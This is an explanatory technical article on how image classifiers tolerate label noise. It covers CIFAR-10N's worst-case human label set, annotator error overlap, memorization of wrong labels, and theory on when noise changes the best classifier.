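# How robust trained classifiers are to systematic and worst-case annotator errors

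## Label noise, annotators and the ways a classifier can be unreliable

A classifier is a program that assigns each item, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from training items labeled by people or, increasingly, by other models. Some of these labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise. They study how much label noise, and what kinds, a classifier can be trained on before its answers become unreliable.

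CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, has been used to test image classifiers since 2009. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size a truck can look so much like a car that annotators, who must choose one of the ten classes, often label it "automobile". Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other at a rate of roughly 25–30%, well above the rate for other classes.

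Training then adjusts the network so that these pixels yield a higher probability of "automobile". One such image changes very little, but a few hundred blurred trucks with the same wrong label can shift the boundary between the two classes, so that the trained classifier labels a new blurred truck "automobile", perhaps with 90% confidence.

The clean label is the one the experimenter treats as correct when scoring, here "truck", although it can itself be mistaken. The noisy label is the one used in training, here "automobile". The two agree for most items. The noise rate is the share of training items for which they differ, so if they differ for 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the noise rate is 20%.

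A single rate leaves out which classes people confuse. For that, researchers use a transition matrix, with entries

T(i,j) = P(noisy label j given true class i).

Each row of T sums to 1. The diagonal entry T(i,i) is the share of class i that gets the right label, and the noise rate is the average of 1 − T(i,i) over classes, weighted by class size.

### Three families of noise

The numbers below are invented for a toy problem with three equally common classes in which half the images are sharp and half are blurred. The noise rate is 20% in all three families.

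| Family | True class | P("automobile") | P("truck") | P("ship") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | automobile | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | truck | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| | ship | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Class-dependent | automobile | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| | truck | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| | ship | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Instance-dependent, sharp images | automobile | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | truck | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
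| | ship | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Instance-dependent, blurred images | automobile | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| | truck | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| | ship | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over all wrong classes, regardless of the item. With K classes and noise rate ε, every off-diagonal entry of the noise transition matrix equals ε/(K − 1). Some experimenters instead pick a share of the items and redraw their labels from all the classes, including the right one, so the nominal noise rate overstates the share of wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the conversion, by which a nominal 40% with ten classes corresponds to 36% of labels being wrong.

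In class-dependent noise, the chance of each error depends only on the item's true class. A common special case is pair noise, where each class flips into just one other. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of each error also depends on the item itself, so the transition matrix becomes a function T(x) of the image x.

Averaging the table's rows for sharp and blurred images gives exactly the class-dependent rows. Two training sets can therefore have the same transition matrix and still lead a classifier to learn different things, because in one the errors occur on the blurred images and in the other they occur anywhere in the class.

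Human label noise appears to be mostly instance-dependent. Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters by appearance, then compared the flip probabilities in each cluster with those of an artificial, class-dependent imitation of the same labels. In nine of the ten classes, all but automobiles, the human labels differed from the imitation by more than chance would explain.

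Experimenters have nonetheless relied heavily on the two simpler kinds of label noise, partly for convenience. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), for example, leaves out instance-dependent noise because it is complicated to generate and because other studies had used the simpler kinds.

The names for types of label noise vary between papers. Many authors call symmetric, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", respectively. The meaning of "uniform" also varies. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, use it for symmetric noise, while *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses it for any noise whose matrix is the same for every item, including all class-dependent noise.

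### Random errors, systematic errors and two kinds of worst case

A random error is a slip, such as a click on the wrong button. If three annotators label each image independently and each errs as in the symmetric rows of the table, at least two choose the right class about 90% of the time. With more annotators, the figure approaches 100%.

For the blurred trucks, however, each annotator says "automobile" with probability 0.52, so "automobile" wins a majority 53% of the time with three annotators and about 90% of the time with 1,001. This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in the same direction on similar items, so adding more labels of the same kind makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) makes a similar distinction for crowd labelling between random slips, which are probably easy to fix, and errors on images that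 people find hard, which are more difficult to fix.

When the records show who gave each label, a method can estimate an annotator confusion matrix, which is a transition matrix for one person, and give some people's labels more weight than other people's. This is called learning from crowds. It should help against a careless annotator, but it has much less information for correcting a mistake that all the annotators make, such as giving the same blurred truck the same wrong label.

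"Worst-case" describes how somebody selects or places the errors, and it has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In one sense, "worst-case" error means the worst of the labels that people actually gave. The experimenter collects several labels per image and builds a worst-case label set by keeping a wrong label wherever at least one annotator erred. With three annotators who each err independently 20% of the time, this selection raises the noise rate to 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. If all three mislabelled the same 20% of images, the rate would stay at 20%. Real label sets fall somewhere between, depending on how much the annotators' mistakes overlap.

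In the other meaning, the worst case is the most damaging set of label errors an opponent could choose. An opponent who may change 5% of CIFAR-10's training labels can change 2,500, enough to relabel half of the 5,000 trucks as automobiles. Symmetric noise at the same rate would mislabel only about 250 trucks and spread them over the other nine classes.

Errors placed like this are called adversarial label noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates poisoning attacks from noise processes, and its mathematical setup allows the corruption of one example to depend on earlier examples and corruptions. This dependence lets an opponent concentrate the damage. In the strongest model the paper covers, the opponent can alter the item as well as its label.

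Success against one kind of worst case is weak evidence of success against the other. Human annotators mix up classes that people find confusable, while an opponent can choose any wrong label. A guarantee against an opponent with a 5% budget also does not cover a worst-case human-labelled set in which 40% of the labels are wrong.

### Memorization

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether, and when, the network fits them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit wrong labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks on them. One of these, a small version of Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. It had memorized the labels, meaning that it reproduced each training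 item's label without learning any rule that carries over to new items.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a 34-layer network on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but it later switched to the wrong labels it had been given.

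They also proved that the same two phases occur in a simple linear model, and the arithmetic of the training step shows why. Each item pushes on the network in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. With ten classes, 40% wrong labels and an untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.1, a correctly labelled item pushes the output for the true class up with strength 0.9, and a mislabelled one pushes it down with strength 0.1. Weighted by their shares of the data, the upward push is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the downward push is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the correct labels have much more influence. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the upward push is only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the downward push is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the wrong labels have more influence from then on.

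Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 40% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. Accuracy on clean test labels peaked at 96.5% around the fifth epoch (one pass through the training data). At that point, the network still gave the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. By epoch 200, it reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%.

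The usual order can reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, like hours on a clock) and found that the networks fit the wrong labels faster than the correct ones in the first epochs. They saw the same on MNIST. In these runs the network processed the whole training set at every step. Image classifiers usually train on small random batches, as Baygorrea and Gomes's did, so the older finding is probably still the better guide to ordinary practice. Liu and Lu also found that a network can memorize wrong labels without losing what it has learned. With 80% of the labels wrong, they could filter the network's weights and recover a nearly perfect rule for the arithmetic, even though the unfiltered outputs were badly corrupted.

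All of these experiments used artificial errors. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with artificial ones that had the same transition matrix, and found that networks memorized the human errors more readily. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. That seems right for the truck. If a network already gives "automobile" a fairly high probability for a blurred truck, it needs to change little to fit that label, whereas labeling a sharp picture of a truck "frog" conflicts with what the network has learned from other images.

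### Measures, and the usual test

Most studies report accuracy, but a classifier with high accuracy can still fail in several other ways. The arithmetic below assumes a test set of 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and a classifier that gets 95 right in every class except trucks.

| Measure | Definition | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test items whose predicted class matches the clean label | (9 × 95 + 60) / 1,000 = 91.5% |
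| Per-class accuracy | The same share within one class | 60 of 100 trucks = 60% |
| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy among groups fixed in advance | Sharp trucks 46/50 = 92%, blurred trucks 14/50 = 28%; the worst is 28% |
| Brier score | Squared gaps between predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the clean class, 0 for the rest), summed over classes and averaged over items; lower is better | Automobile 0.7, truck 0.2, ship 0.1, for a truck: 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14 |
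| Calibration error | Gap between average confidence and accuracy within bands of confidence, weighted by the size of each band | Half the predictions at 90% confidence and 80% right, half at 60% and 58% right: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06 |
| AUROC | Probability that a detector ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other; 50% is chance | Familiar items score 0.9 and 0.6, unfamiliar ones 0.7 and 0.3: 3 of 4 pairs in the right order = 75% |

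Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. It is of little use alone, because a program that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated on this test set but cannot tell the classes apart. The Brier score penalizes both that program, which gets 0.90 where a perfect classifier gets 0, and the confidently wrong one, so the two measures are useful together.

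AUROC is used mainly to evaluate out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything in the training classes, such as a photograph of a meal given to a classifier trained only on vehicles and animals. A detector typically scores each image by something like the classifier's confidence. If wrong labels have made the classifier less confident on blurred trucks, a blurred truck and a meal may get similar scores.

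In the usual test of robustness, researchers train on noisy labels and score on clean ones. Wei and colleagues trained on the 50,000 relabelled images and scored on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images with their original labels. They also trained on artificial labels with the same transition matrix, as did Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. This matches the error rates between classes, so any difference in the results comes from which images within each class are mislabelled.

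Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set aside 1,000 cleanly labelled images to decide when to stop training, and compared the outcome with training to the end. Both choices call for some caution. In the MNIST figures above, stopping at the right epoch raises accuracy by about 30 points, but someone with only noisy labels has to find that epoch some other way.

The clean labels can also be wrong. In CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish that were officially labelled "flatfish" but that annotators tended to label "man". The scoring counts "man" as an error, though the pictures show both. It is harder to notice when the scoring counts a wrong answer as correct. If the people who labelled the test set had also mistaken blurred trucks for automobiles, a classifier that learned their mistake would not be penalised for repeating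 it.

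## Building a worst-case label set from repeated human labels

Building a worst-case label set requires several human labels for each item and a clean label to compare them with. CIFAR-10 already had clean labels, so Wei and colleagues only had to collect human ones to build the worst-case set in CIFAR-10N.

1. Take the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.
2. Have three different Mechanical Turk workers label each image.
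3. Compare the three answers with the clean label.
4. If any answer is wrong, pick one of the wrong answers at random and make it the training label.
5. If all three answers are right, keep the clean label.

If two people label a truck correctly and a third labels it "automobile", its label in the worst-case training set is "automobile". The same 150,000 answers also yield four label sets with fewer errors.

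| Label set | Rule for each image | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority vote, with a random pick if all three answers differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1 | The first answer submitted | 17.23% |
| Random 2 | The second answer submitted | 18.12% |
| Random 3 | The third answer submitted | 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong answer wherever there is one | 40.21% |

Each "Random" set mixes labels from many people, so its noise rate is roughly that of a typical answer. The choice of set greatly affects a network trained in the ordinary way. In *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise*, Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023) measured 83.59% test accuracy with the aggregate labels and 59.01% with the worst ones.

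### Pay, time limits and rejected work

Wei and colleagues first ran a few trial batches and learned that bots submit meaningless answers, that some workers skip the hard images, and that a few very active people could largely determine the pattern of errors. They designed the main collection to address these problems.

Wei and colleagues split the images at random into ten batches of 5,000 and grouped them into tasks of ten images. A worker earned $0.03 per task, had two minutes to finish it, and had to label every image before submitting. Workers who completed at least seven tasks shared a $200 bonus. Wei and colleagues never used the clean labels to accept or reject work. They blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern, such as the same class for every image.

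A total of 747 people labelled an average of 201 images each (standard deviation 329). They spent about 47 seconds on each task, or under five seconds per image.

These conditions probably explain much of the 18% noise rate. CIFAR-10H, an earlier relabelling of CIFAR-10's test images, had no time limit and excluded participants who scored below 75% on easy images. Wei and colleagues put the noise rate of a single CIFAR-10H label at about 5%. They think the filtering hides real human noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate cheap crowd labelling. But an employer who screens annotators would see a rate closer to 5%, and three independent labels at that rate would give a worst-case set with only 14% noise.

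The noise rate of the worst-case set also varied a lot between batches, from 30.44% in the cleanest to 59.44% in the third, which was the noisiest. The images were in random order, so differences in image difficulty are unlikely to explain this. Wei and colleagues suspect that more people gave malicious, low-quality answers in the third batch.

### How far the workers' mistakes overlap

Wei and colleagues do not calculate how often the three workers mislabeled the same images, but the published rates give a good indication.

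The three single-answer sets have an average noise rate of 17.66%. Suppose every answer had this chance of being wrong, whatever the image, and the workers erred independently. The share of images with at least one wrong answer, which is the noise rate of the worst-case set, would then be

1 − (1 − 0.1766)³ = 44.2%.

A majority vote can fail only if at least two answers are wrong, and the chance of that would be

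3 × 0.1766² × 0.8234 + 0.1766³ = 8.3%.

This second figure is an upper limit on the noise rate of the aggregate set, because when two wrong answers differ, the random pick is sometimes right. The observed rates are 40.21% and 9.03%. Fewer images have at least one wrong answer, and more have at least two, than expected if mistakes were independent, so the mistakes cluster on some images.

Differences between batches account for little of this clustering, although a batch with worse workers has more errors on all its images. Repeating the calculation within each batch and averaging the results gives 43.9% and at most 8.5%. In nine of the ten batches, the observed worst-case rate was 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points below the value expected if errors were independent.

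The third batch is the exception, at 59.44% against 58.0%, possibly because a few careless people labelled much of it. Nobody could label the same image twice, so each person's errors would have fallen on different images, which raises the worst-case rate more than the same number of errors on fewer images would.

The overall overlap is modest. The observed rate is about 15% of the way from the value expected under independence to 17.66%, the value for complete overlap.

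The published error rates imply that for between 68% and 78% of the wrong labels in the worst-case set, the other two workers gave the image its clean label. For every 100 images there were 52.99 wrong answers, and they fell on 40.21 images. Counting one wrong answer for each of these images leaves 12.78 over, so at most 12.78 images in 100 had more than one. At least 9.03 did, because the majority vote was wrong on that many. That leaves 27 to 31 images on which only one of the three workers was wrong.

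That range matters when using this set to study systematic error, because a majority vote would have corrected most of these labels. Some of them may still follow a pattern. If 30% of workers would mistake a certain blurred truck for an automobile, the most likely result with three workers is one wrong answer, and the same mistake will recur on similar trucks.

All three workers rarely gave the same wrong answer. Their answers matched for 60.27% of the images and were all right for 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong answer for about 0.5%, or some 240 images. The count is approximate because the published figures for the third batch conflict, with three matching answers for 40.20% of its images but three right answers for 40.56%. The clean label may be wrong for some of the 240 images.

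### Testing whether errors depend on the image

Clustered errors alone do not show that the noise is instance-dependent. If all trucks were equally hard to label and all frogs equally easy, mistakes would be concentrated among trucks even though the chance of error depended only on the class. Wei and colleagues therefore compared clusters of similar-looking images within each class.

To form the clusters, they trained a 34-layer network on the clean labels and grouped images for which it computed similar lists of numbers just before its final layer. They then counted the workers' labels in each cluster, which gave five versions of the truck row of the transition matrix.

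In each of the 50 clusters, they measured the squared distance between the human row and the row from the artificial, class-dependent labels. To see how much rows differ by chance, they also measured the distance between two artificial rows from different clusterings of the same data. They repeated this ten times with randomly altered copies of the images and compared the two groups of distances with a t-test. If only chance were at work, the probability of so large a gap between the averages would be 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ for the whole dataset.

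The exact number deserves little weight because all ten repetitions reuse the same human answers, and a t-test that treats them as independent will give too small a p-value. The conclusion is still plausible, since people find blurred or oddly posed images harder to label. The evidence for CIFAR-100N, the companion set for CIFAR-100, is more mixed. The same test gave a p-value of 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ overall, but only about 50 of the 100 classes passed the usual 0.05 threshold on their own. Wei and colleagues conclude that human noise may be class-dependent for certain classes. Those classes could also have missed the threshold for lack of data, as CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, or about 100 per cluster, with one human label each.

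Picking the worst of several labels has an especially strong effect on hard images. If each of m annotators independently gives an image its clean label with probability q, the image keeps that label in the worst-case set with probability qᵐ. In the toy problem of sharp and blurred trucks, q was 0.97 for a sharp truck and 0.47 for a blurred one. With three annotators, 91% of the sharp trucks keep the label "truck", but only 10% of the blurred ones do. About 88% of the blurred trucks end up as "automobile", compared with 52% when a single annotator labels each image. The network is therefore trained on blurred trucks that mostly share the same wrong label, instead of a nearly even mix of right and wrong labels.

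The selection also amplifies the effect of workers' preferences between similar classes on the labels. Workers chose "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer" more often than the reverse, and Wei and colleagues found that the resulting class imbalance is clearest in the worst-case set.

### CIFAR-100N, where the noise needs no selection

CIFAR-100N has no worst-case label set because only one worker labelled each image. Workers were paid $0.07 per task and saw five enlarged images at a time. For each image, they chose one of 20 broad groups, such as "fish" or "trees", and then a class within that group, with an example picture to help. They chose the wrong class for 40.20% of the images and the wrong group for 25.60%.

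The 40.20% noise rate is almost the same as that of the CIFAR-10N worst-case set, but it comes from single workers' labels, without anyone choosing among their answers afterwards.

CIFAR-100N is probably also the better place to look for systematic error. Each class has 500 images, but workers gave the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was a wrong class. In Wei and colleagues' trials, combining three workers' answers lowered the noise rate less than it did for CIFAR-10N, as one would expect if workers shared more of their mistakes. Some of the disagreement is over pictures that show two things, such as the man with the flatfish, where the worker's answer is defensible.

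### Variants with more annotators

*dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-case idea to a task that requires some expertise. Its photographs show 15 kinds of animal in four groups of lookalikes. They come from iNaturalist, a website where naturalists post and check each other's sightings. The clean labels are identifications that several users had confirmed.

Twenty student assistants gave each of the 10,484 training images about five labels. All received a basic tutorial, and some received further training on particular groups of animals so that their expertise would differ. Each annotator moved sliders to show how likely each class was, and the class with the highest value counts as the label. The labels were right 67.3% of the time, and most errors were confusions within a group of lookalikes.

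Herde and colleagues made seven variants from these labels. One keeps every label. Three keep one, two or a varying number of randomly chosen labels per image. The other three, named worst-1, worst-2 and worst-v, keep the same numbers of labels but use wrong ones wherever they exist. Only 22.4% of the labels in worst-1 are right, compared with 37.3% in worst-2 and 54.8% in worst-v. A majority vote over all the labels is right for 80.7% of the images.

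Here too, annotators tend to make mistakes on the same images. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, about 14% of the images would have no wrong label among their five, but 22.4% had none. This shared difficulty is also more visible than in CIFAR-10N. The worst-1 and worst-2 figures together imply that about 48% of the images had at least two wrong labels, which is roughly six in ten of the images with any wrong label. In CIFAR-10N, that share is between 22% and 32%, though having three labels per image instead of five left less opportunity for a second error.

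Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, made the same seven variants for dopanim and four other datasets: mgc (music clips to sort by genre), label-me (photographs of scenes), reuters (news articles to sort by topic) and spc (sentences from film reviews to mark as positive or negative). The last two extend the construction to text. The table gives percentages of wrong labels, with CIFAR-10N added for comparison.

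| Dataset | Classes | Labels per item | All labels | Majority vote | Worst-2 | Worst-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 10 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 | not made | 40.2 |
| label-me | 8 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 23.7 | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| spc | 2 | 5.5 | 20.9 | 11.0 | 47.1 | 63.4 |
| reuters | 8 | 3.0 | 40.4 | 35.5 | 54.0 | 69.2 |
| dopanim | 15 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 62.7 | 77.6 |
| mgc | 10 | 4.2 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 72.5 | 87.4 |

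Majority voting halves the noise in CIFAR-10N and nearly halves it in spc, but it barely helps in label-me and reuters. Those two datasets have few labels per item, which limits voting, but CIFAR-10N has only three per item, so part of the reason is probably that annotators make the same mistakes.

Some of the worst-1 sets are so noisy that it is unclear what a good result on them would mean. In mgc, 12.6% of the worst-1 labels are right, while labels drawn at random from the ten genres would be right about 10% of the time. In spc, which has two classes, 63.4% of the worst-1 labels are wrong, so random labels would be more accurate, as would reversing every label. However, a learner trained only on these labels has no information showing that they should be reversed.

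### Choosing the worst people

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, also wanted a difficult set of human labels, but they got it by selecting annotators. They started from CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 test images. They considered the full data unrealistically easy because it has about 50 labels per image and high agreement.

They ranked the annotators by accuracy against the clean labels, took the 25 worst, and kept adding the next worst until each of the 10,000 images had at least one label. Each annotator they added also had to share at least one labelled image with someone already chosen. The resulting set, called "Hardest", has 511 annotators and an average of about ten labels per image.

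The average annotator in Hardest is right 90.9% of the time. The same data has about 51 labels per image, 5% of them wrong, so selecting the worst label for each image would mislabel 93% of the images if errors were independent. Errors concentrated on the same images would lower that figure, but the worst-case set would still be far noisier than Hardest, even though its labels came from careful annotators.

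Goh and colleagues also kept every label from their chosen annotators, right or wrong, so a method for learning from crowds can estimate how reliable each person is. Selecting labels one by one distorts those estimates. In dopanim, the average annotator is right on 65.6% of the images in the full data and 25.8% in worst-1. An annotator confusion matrix estimated from worst-1 mostly reflects how the experimenter selected the labels, so a crowd method that does badly there might do well on the same people's unselected labels.

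### Objections to the construction, and the case for it

Wei and colleagues made the worst-case set to provide a challenging test and to "cover highly possible mistakes from human annotators". The main argument in its favour is that a person gave every wrong label in it to that particular image. An experimenter who flipped labels artificially to get 40% noise on CIFAR-10 would have to guess which images people find confusing and what they confuse them with. The worst-case set also has the same images, workers and test set as the milder sets, so comparing the sets isolates the effect of the labels.

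That argument applies more to the individual errors than to their combination. No annotator or ordinary way of combining annotators' labels produced a set in which 40% of the labels are wrong. A company that paid for three labels per image would take a majority vote and get about 9% noise, and one that paid for a single label per image would get about 18%.

The selection also requires the clean labels, so anyone able to make it would train on those instead. Someone without the clean labels could not produce the worst-case set, even by accident. In this respect, the construction resembles an attack by someone who knows the correct labels but can use only labels that people have given.

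However, such an opponent could do more damage. When an image has several different wrong labels, Wei and colleagues pick one at random, whereas an opponent would pick the one that hurts the classifier most. An opponent might also leave some images correctly labeled to make the other errors harder to detect. "Worst" therefore refers to the number of errors, and a different choice among the same human labels might lower accuracy further.

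Ambiguous images and mistakes in the clean labels cause a smaller problem. Whenever an annotator disagrees with the clean label, the experimenter keeps the annotator's label as an error, even if the annotator was right. This is unlikely to matter much for CIFAR-10, since earlier checks cited by Goh and colleagues found few errors in its original labels. It would matter more for a dataset like CIFAR-100, where many images show more than one thing.

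The main practical difficulty is that the noise rate rises with the number of people who labelled each item. With independent errors at CIFAR-10N's rate of 17.66%, three annotators give a worst-case set with 44% noise, five give 62%, and ten give 86%, although the annotators are no worse. Real datasets show the same effect. Individual labels are wrong more often in label-me than in spc (26.0% against 20.9%), yet label-me's worst-1 set is much less noisy (41.1% against 63.4%), mainly because it has 2.5 labels per item and spc has 5.5. If a method works on one dataset's worst-case labels but fails on another's, the reason may just be that the first dataset has fewer labels per item. Drawing the same number of labels for every item before selecting the worst would remove this difference, although the datasets would still differ in item difficulty and number of classes.

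## What theory says about random, systematic and worst-case errors

A worst-case label set gets noisier as more people label each item, but a higher noise rate does not always make the classifier worse. Theorists explain this by imagining a learner with unlimited data. It would learn how often each noisy label occurs for every kind of image, and it would make the fewest mistakes on those labels by always predicting the most frequent one. This ideal rule, called the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels, is right only where the true class is still the most frequent label.

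### When the true class stays on top

Suppose every image has one unambiguous true class. Under symmetric noise with K classes and noise rate ε, each wrong label has probability ε/(K − 1), so the true class stays on top as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), or equivalently ε < (K − 1)/K.

With ten classes and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the limit is 90%. At 85% noise, the true label still appears 15% of the time and each wrong label only about 9.4%. Under pair noise, all the errors go to one partner class, so the condition becomes 1 − ε > ε and the limit is 50%.

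Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Label Noise*. If the classes are unambiguous, the noise is harmless in the limit of unlimited data exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in every row of the transition matrix T(x), for every item x. They also trained a small network on MNIST at increasing rates of symmetric noise. Its accuracy stayed close to the best achievable until the rate neared 90%, then fell sharply.

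Annotator errors can change the best guess more easily when images are ambiguous. Suppose that, among images too blurred to tell apart, 55% are trucks and 45% are automobiles, and that annotators label 20% of the trucks "automobile" but never make the reverse mistake. Then 44% of the images are labelled "truck" and 56% "automobile", so the best guess changes from truck to automobile. Zhu and colleagues prove that noise leaves the best guess unchanged for every possible set of images if and only if the errors on each image fall evenly on all the wrong classes, at a rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. Human annotators prefer some wrong classes to others, so their labels have no such general guarantee.

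### Equal noise rates, unequal damage

Suppose annotators give the same wrong label 60% of the time on 20% of the images in a ten-class dataset, and make random errors 10% of the time on the rest. The noise rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. The Bayes classifier for these labels is wrong on every image in the first group, or 20% of the total. Symmetric noise at the same 20% rate would add no errors. Changing the two error rates separately shows that the noise rate is only loosely related to the classifier's error rate.

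| Same wrong label, on 20% of images | Random errors, on the other 80% | Noise rate | Images the Bayes classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| 60% | 80% | 76% | 20% |
| 40% | 15% | 20% | 0% |

If the rest of an image's labels are correct, a wrong class needs at least half of the labels to overtake the true class. A noise rate of ε can therefore cause this on at most a share 2ε of unambiguous images, and possibly on none. The worst-case label set of CIFAR-10N has a noise rate of 40.21%, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to about 80%.

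To narrow this down, Zhu and colleagues took image features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and fitted one linear classifier to the clean labels and another to the worst-case ones. They compared the two classifiers' predictions on test images and conjectured that the wrong class is the most likely label for at most 4% of images. The estimate could miss systematic errors confined to small groups of images, because a linear classifier may be too simple to treat blurred trucks differently from other trucks. It is still far below 80%, and it suggests that most of the wrong labels in that set are outnumbered by right ones on similar images.

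A classifier needs more data for images on which the true class leads only narrowly in the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the "relative signal strength". For each rival class, they divide the true class's lead over it in the noisy labels by the same lead in the clean labels, and the smallest ratio is the strength. If an image is certainly a truck but its noisy labels are 60% "truck", 30% "automobile" and 10% "ship", "automobile" gives the smallest ratio, so the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If a wrong class leads in the noisy labels, the strength is zero.

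Under the lower bound, for any learning method there is some problem on which its extra error is at least the sum of two terms. The first is (1 − 1/K) times the share of images with too little signal, and it does not shrink as the training set grows. The second is proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n), where κ is the signal strength on the other images and n is the number of training items. This term shrinks with more data, but getting it down to a given value takes about 11 times as much data at κ = 0.3 as at κ = 1.

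Choosing the model that best fits the noisy labels, without trying to handle the noise, comes close to this bound. This result assumes a family of models that is simple relative to the amount of data. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network that can memorize every label, and it isn't an argument against using robust methods on such networks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained directly on noisy labels often overfit.

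### What picking the worst of three does

Suppose that on one type of image each annotator independently gives the same wrong class with probability p. The share of wrong labels in a worst-of-three set is then

1 − (1 − p)³.

If three annotators each err independently with probability p, the worst-of-three label is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which passes one half at p = 20.6%. Above that rate, an error that only a minority of annotators make becomes the majority among the worst-of-three labels. At p = 30%, 65.7% of these labels are wrong, compared with 21.6% under a majority vote over the same answers. A classifier trained on the worst-of-three labels will then learn the wrong answer, even though it would have learned the right one from the majority vote or from single labels.

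With m annotators the tipping point is 1 − 0.5^(1/m), which falls quickly.

| Annotators per image | Individual error rate at which the wrong label becomes the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |

Errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes are much less dangerous. The true class then remains the most common label in a worst-of-three set until the share of wrong labels, 1 − (1 − p)³, reaches 90%, which happens when each annotator's error rate p is 53.6%. Worst-of-three selection therefore does the most harm where annotators tend to choose the same wrong class.

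The calculation assumes that every image of the type is equally hard. Suppose instead that p averages 25% because annotators never err on half of the images and err half the time on the others. The formula with p = 25% gives 57.8% wrong labels, but the true figure is 43.8%, the average of 0% on the easy half and 87.5% on the hard half. If a network can tell the halves apart, it will learn the wrong class for the hard half; otherwise, it will probably learn the right class for both.

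### Losses that tolerate noise, and losses that correct for it

Training minimizes a loss, which penalizes each prediction according to the item's label. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if a prediction's penalties under all the possible labels always add up to the same total. Mean absolute error is symmetric. Its penalty is 2(1 − u), where u is the probability the network gives the labelled class, so the penalties over ten classes always total 18. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is not symmetric, because its penalty is −log u and the total grows without limit as the network becomes more confident.

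Because the loss is symmetric, the penalties for the wrong labels add up to C minus the penalty for the right one. Under symmetric noise, this gives

average noisy loss = εC/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × average clean loss.

For mean absolute error with ten classes and 40% noise, the average noisy loss is 0.8 + 0.56 × the average clean loss. The multiplier is positive whenever the noise rate ε is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, so the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. This holds for any data and any family of models.

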